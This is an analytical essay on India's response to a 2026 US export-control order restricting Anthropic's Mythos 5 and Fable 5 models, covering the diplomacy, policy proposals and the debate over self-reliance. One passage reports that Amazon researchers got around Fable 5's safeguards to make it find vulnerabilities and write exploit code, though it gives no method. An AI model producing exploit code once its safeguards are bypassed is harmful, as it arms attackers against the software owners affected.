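Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic started that programme in April so that organisations responsible for important software could find and fix security flaws before attackers exploited them. The first partners used an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

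The Indian government wanted to join Project Glasswing. *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called the challenge posed by Mythos "unprecedented" and that officials were negotiating with Anthropic by May. On 2 June the company announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations. Fewer than ten were Indian, some of them government bodies, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. The newspaper lists thirteen other countries in the expansion, and all but Switzerland had been in the AI Diffusion Rule's first tier, so in this programme India was grouped with close US allies.

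### The terms of the order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted the models with an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. That included its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

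Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. Lutnick's letter said the reason for the restrictions was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

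The order went much further than that reason required. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the regulations Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, yet he applied the restriction to everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident. Because he made no exception for allies, the order treated Britain, Japan, India and Russia alike, and India had no grounds on 12 June to complain about its rank.

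The order was also harsher for most Indian users than the AI Diffusion Rule, which had let them use the best American models over the internet. The order treated that use as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had taken the opposite position on remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power it now claimed. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

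The procedure gave foreign users even less information and time to respond. The Commerce Department had published the AI Diffusion Rule with four months' notice and a comment period, so an Indian company could study the conditions and prepare an application. The June letter was confidential and took effect at once. According to S&P Global, the department's Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to.

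Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) recounts that some observers suspected the administration was singling out Anthropic. The company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Indian customers could have protected themselves by switching to another American supplier if the restrictions were only about Anthropic. But on 26 June, a second developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also reports that OpenAI found the government's reviews of its model unsustainable.

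### How access returned

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, after which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex or to their foreign employees. According to Anthropic, these were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

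As with the AI Diffusion Rule, pressure within the United States probably did more than Indian pressure to end the restrictions. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked Lutnick to lift them. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Indian officials raised the matter in Washington only a few days before the controls ended, and Fable 5 became available again in every country at the same time.

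Access to Mythos 5 took longer to restore. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reported that the US government had kept its export restrictions on the model and that only the original Glasswing participants could use it. Anthropic said instead that the controls on both models had ended, but that it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones. Anthropic's account is the better evidence on the legal position. On both accounts, Indian organisations were still waiting for access, and the US government still had a say in when they would get it.

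It is unclear what happened to the Indian bodies that joined Glasswing in early June. Nobody disclosed their names, and the order covered Mythos 5, not the Mythos Preview they had been promised. MeitY's S. Krishnan said on 13 July that the government was still negotiating access, so the agency he had in mind had probably not joined Glasswing.

That agency was CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team. In early November, about six months after the negotiations that Chaudhuri described, sources in the ministry said CERT-In had gained access to Mythos. According to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, CERT-In planned to start with limited data in an isolated environment. "The cure should not be worse than the problem," the sources said. Anthropic has not published the terms of access, so outsiders cannot tell how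 much notice India would get if Washington reversed its decision.

Other Indian organisations have more ways to use Anthropic's restricted models than they had in June. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that companies on its enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model instructions. By late November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply to use its successor directly, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. As of December 2026, Indians can use the public models as others do, and CERT-In has the restricted one. An Indian bank or power company must apply for the restricted model and pass Anthropic's checks.

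### "We can't have abrupt cut-offs"

India raised the shutdown with the US government at the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington in late June. Krishnan led for India and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg for the United States. Krishnan told the news agency ANI that India had asked how American models could be a reliable source of technology, because "we can't have abrupt cut-offs". He said the Americans had explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue".

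Krishnan objected to uncertainty. He did not dispute Washington's right to control the models or ask it to stop distinguishing between countries, and he saw the answer he got as a benefit of being a trusted partner.

Krishnan described the American promise more strongly to the South China Morning Post. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reported it as a pledge that access would continue. Krishnan's own words, quoted in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026), were more tentative. He spoke of "an understanding" that technology would not be cut off once the United States had provided it, and added, "I think that was an assurance."

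Helberg was vaguer in public and did not repeat the assurance. He called the talks too sensitive to discuss. The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout* quotes him promising a "gradual measured approach to how we release Anthropic's models". His "we" suggests that the US government has a say in what Anthropic, a private company, releases. Thirty-five countries signed a joint statement at the summit. By Patel's summary, they promised to expand access to computing power and support trusted models, but did not mention cut-offs.

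Even as Krishnan reads it, the assurance covers only the models India already has, which in late June were the older American ones and from 1 July also included Fable 5. It did not help CERT-In get Mythos, and it may have given American officials a reason to go slowly, because anything they provided would be harder to take back. Indian government sources seemed to expect delay. According to *US-India AI Talks* (2026), they said on 30 June that Washington wanted to place some restrictions on AI before it spread widely, and that India was supporting its own models to gain strategic autonomy.

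### Self-reliance and substitute models

Discussion in India focused on self-reliance from the first day. Indian technology leaders urged companies to treat the order as a wake-up call while acknowledging that it had no direct impact yet, according to *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026). Few businesses could have come to depend on a model released three days earlier, and Anthropic's older models still worked.

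After the shutdown, Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reported calls for a fund of $5 billion a year and wider use of open-source models. In one year, such a fund would spend four times the IndiaAI Mission's original five-year budget. Major General Dilawar Singh (2026), in *The Anthropic Suspension*, treated the shutdown as a clarifying moment for Indian control over AI. Rakshit Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that by 15 June the Indian government had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, to limit the damage from future restrictions.

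Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government's policy institute NITI Aayog, made the most prominent official case for self-reliance. He said on 18 June that the shutdown "only reinforces that India will have to become self-reliant in technology development". In PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*, he admitted that the country lacked its own chips and platforms, though he thought it was catching up. The IndiaAI Mission was supporting at least 12 start-ups building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

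Karandikar wanted India to depend less on foreign suppliers, while Krishnan was asking the United States to be a more reliable one. India had pursued both approaches before, when it negotiated to buy Cray supercomputers and built its own PARAM machines. The two men also had different audiences, since Karandikar was speaking to an Indian news agency and Krishnan had just met American officials.

MeitY's immediate response was through CERT-In, which set up an isolated "war room" where it used other AI models to find and fix software flaws. Krishnan called this a "dry run" for Mythos, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). He estimated that the substitute models had 60% to 70% of Mythos's capability. He was also encouraging departments to spend at least 15% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity.

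Krishnan did not explain what the percentage measured, and a model that finds 65% of the flaws Mythos finds is very different from one that scores 65% as high on a test. Still, the approach made sense because many known flaws go unrepaired for lack of time or money, and a weaker model can help fix them. Anthropic's finding that several older models could reproduce the Amazon results also supports the approach.

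Gupta describes the war room as an independent capability, and officials told the newspaper that India's cybersecurity could no longer depend on outside approval. The war room's independence depends on which models it uses, and Krishnan did not name them in his reported remarks. If CERT-In was sending its code to another American company's servers, a second letter from Lutnick could have shut down the war room too.

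### Proposals for a better tier

Chaudhuri had made the most developed proposal on 18 May, before the order. He expected the United States to share its most capable models first with treaty allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia, many of which already had procedures for receiving controlled technology. India is not a treaty ally and had no such procedures for AI models. He proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor", a set of protocols between the two governments that would make it legal and easier for American companies to give Indian users, businesses and officials their best models.

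He thought India had leverage. Microsoft and Google had invested more than $30 billion there in eight months, and Delhi might restrict market access for companies expanding in India if Indians could not use their best models. This threat is credible against Google but less so against the US government, which was willing to make Anthropic cut off access to its newest models worldwide.

Chaudhuri's forecast soon proved partly wrong, as being a treaty ally mattered less than he expected and being American mattered more. Two weeks later, Anthropic admitted Indian organisations to Glasswing in the same group as those of most allies, and Lutnick's order ten days after that gave the allies no advantage.

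After the order, Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should ask for "allied-tier treatment" or, failing that, open rules for trusted partners that build on agreements such as Pax Silica. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the consultancy AI&Beyond, wanted "transparent, tier-based eligibility" modeled on NATO partnerships or the Quad. He feared that case-by-case approval would turn access to AI into a bargaining tool.

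Narendran asked for a higher tier, with clearer rules as his fallback, and Bindra asked for clearer rules. Neither man wanted Washington to abolish tiers. Allied-tier treatment would not have helped India on 12 June, when the allies lost access too. It might have helped in the months afterwards, if Washington had let allied organisations back into Glasswing before Indian ones.

Published rules would address the uncertainty more directly, but they carry a risk for India that neither man mentions. The AI Diffusion Rule was a published system of tiers with stated criteria, and it placed India in the second tier. India has since negotiated benefits that it might not have qualified for under a rule, including CERT-In's access to Mythos. A fixed standard would protect India from sudden losses only if India met it, and any standard based on export enforcement or formal alliance could exclude it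 again.

None of the three proposals includes advance notice of a cut-off, which Indian users did not get in June. A promise of 90 days' warning would have let a company move its work to another model, whatever India's tier. Such a promise would be hard to get, because Washington acted quickly in the belief that the danger was immediate.

### Did Indian companies move to Chinese models?

Open-weight models offer another kind of protection, because a company that has downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever a foreign government decides. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Gupta reported in July that companies were "increasingly evaluating" two of them, GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Bindra said such models were much cheaper to run on Indian hardware and easier to adapt, but warned that Washington might see widespread use of them as a geopolitical signal.

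There is little evidence that Indian companies switched. Gupta names no company that did and gives no figures, and companies that evaluate a model may not adopt it. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, gives stronger evidence of switching worldwide. A start-up called Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek's models during the shutdown, and Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But OpenRouter's rankings cover customers everywhere, and Lindy's decision doesn't show what Indian banks or software exporters did.

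Gupta also predicts that companies that switch models will be slow to return to Mythos 5 even if they regain access, because they would have to repeat their testing and certification. The point about switching costs is reasonable, but very few companies had ever had access to Mythos 5. Most companies that switched would have been leaving Fable 5, which was available again in less than three weeks.

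Even before the order, observers disagreed about Indian attitudes to Chinese models. Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits* held that India had no desire to pivot to them. Chaudhuri wrote that Indian developers cared about the opportunities in Chinese open models and not about the politics. Both may be right, but about different people. Chaudhuri reported that strategists generally disliked even the open models. He thought it close to reckless to use closed Chinese models to look for flaws in Indian systems, given the two countries' disputed and militarised border.

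Anthropic, meanwhile, was expanding in India, evidently expecting its customers there to stay. In August it made its third senior appointment of the year in the country. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* reports that customers could now have some Claude models process their data on servers in India. Local servers help banks and others that must keep data in the country, but they would not have helped on 12 June, because Lutnick's order applied to foreign users wherever they were.

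### Nuclear comparisons in 2026

The clearest appeals to India's nuclear history that spring came before the shutdown. On 11 May, the anniversary of the first of India's 1998 tests, Uttam Sinha of MP-IDSA published a newspaper column about the tests. He wrote that AI, semiconductors and other new technologies may seem far removed from nuclear weapons, "but the underlying logic remains unchanged" (MP-IDSA, *Uttam Sinha’s Opinion Piece ‘Pokhran II*, 2026). India marks that date as National Technology Day, so the column had an occasion unrelated to Anthropic.

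A week later Chaudhuri cited the negotiation of the civil nuclear agreement, mainly as a lesson in how to bargain. He said it showed how much work it takes to get protected American technology to India, and that a strategic push from the White House eventually succeeded. His argument for a corridor doesn't depend on this history, but it is his best evidence that determined officials can overcome the American bureaucracy.

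In June Shivam Kumar compared the tiers with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but he was writing about the old chip rule. His is the third nuclear comparison in 2026, compared with at least six in 2025 if Chowdhry's remark about atomic energy and Jaishankar's about the 2005 agreement are included. Searches miss articles, so the difference means little, though it is evidence against the comparison having become more common. The comparison did not clearly become more central either, since only Kumar built his argument around it.

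Sudden loss cannot explain the two comparisons from May. Distrust had certainly accumulated. Just Security cited India's second-tier placement and slow American licensing as reasons Indian defence companies were designing software to run on any maker's chips. But that article does not mention nuclear history, and Chaudhuri, who does, was hopeful about Washington. His comparison most likely came from the models' security uses. He was writing about Mythos, thought the United States might license such models as critical to its national security, and listed the nuclear agreement with jet engines and drones as earlier cases of controlled technology.

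The shutdown prompted much talk of self-reliance but little mention of India's nuclear history. Krishnan, Karandikar, Narendran and Bindra did not bring it up in their reported remarks. The parallel is weak, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group shut India out for 34 years from a trade that other countries continued, whereas Lutnick's order affected Canada and Japan as much as India and lasted 18 days.

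Indian officials also had a reason to avoid comparing Mythos to nuclear technology. A model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software is closer to a weapon than a chip is, so the comparison would have strengthened the American case for restricting it. Krishnan was trying to get CERT-In onto the list of approved users, which meant persuading Washington that India would use the model only for defence.
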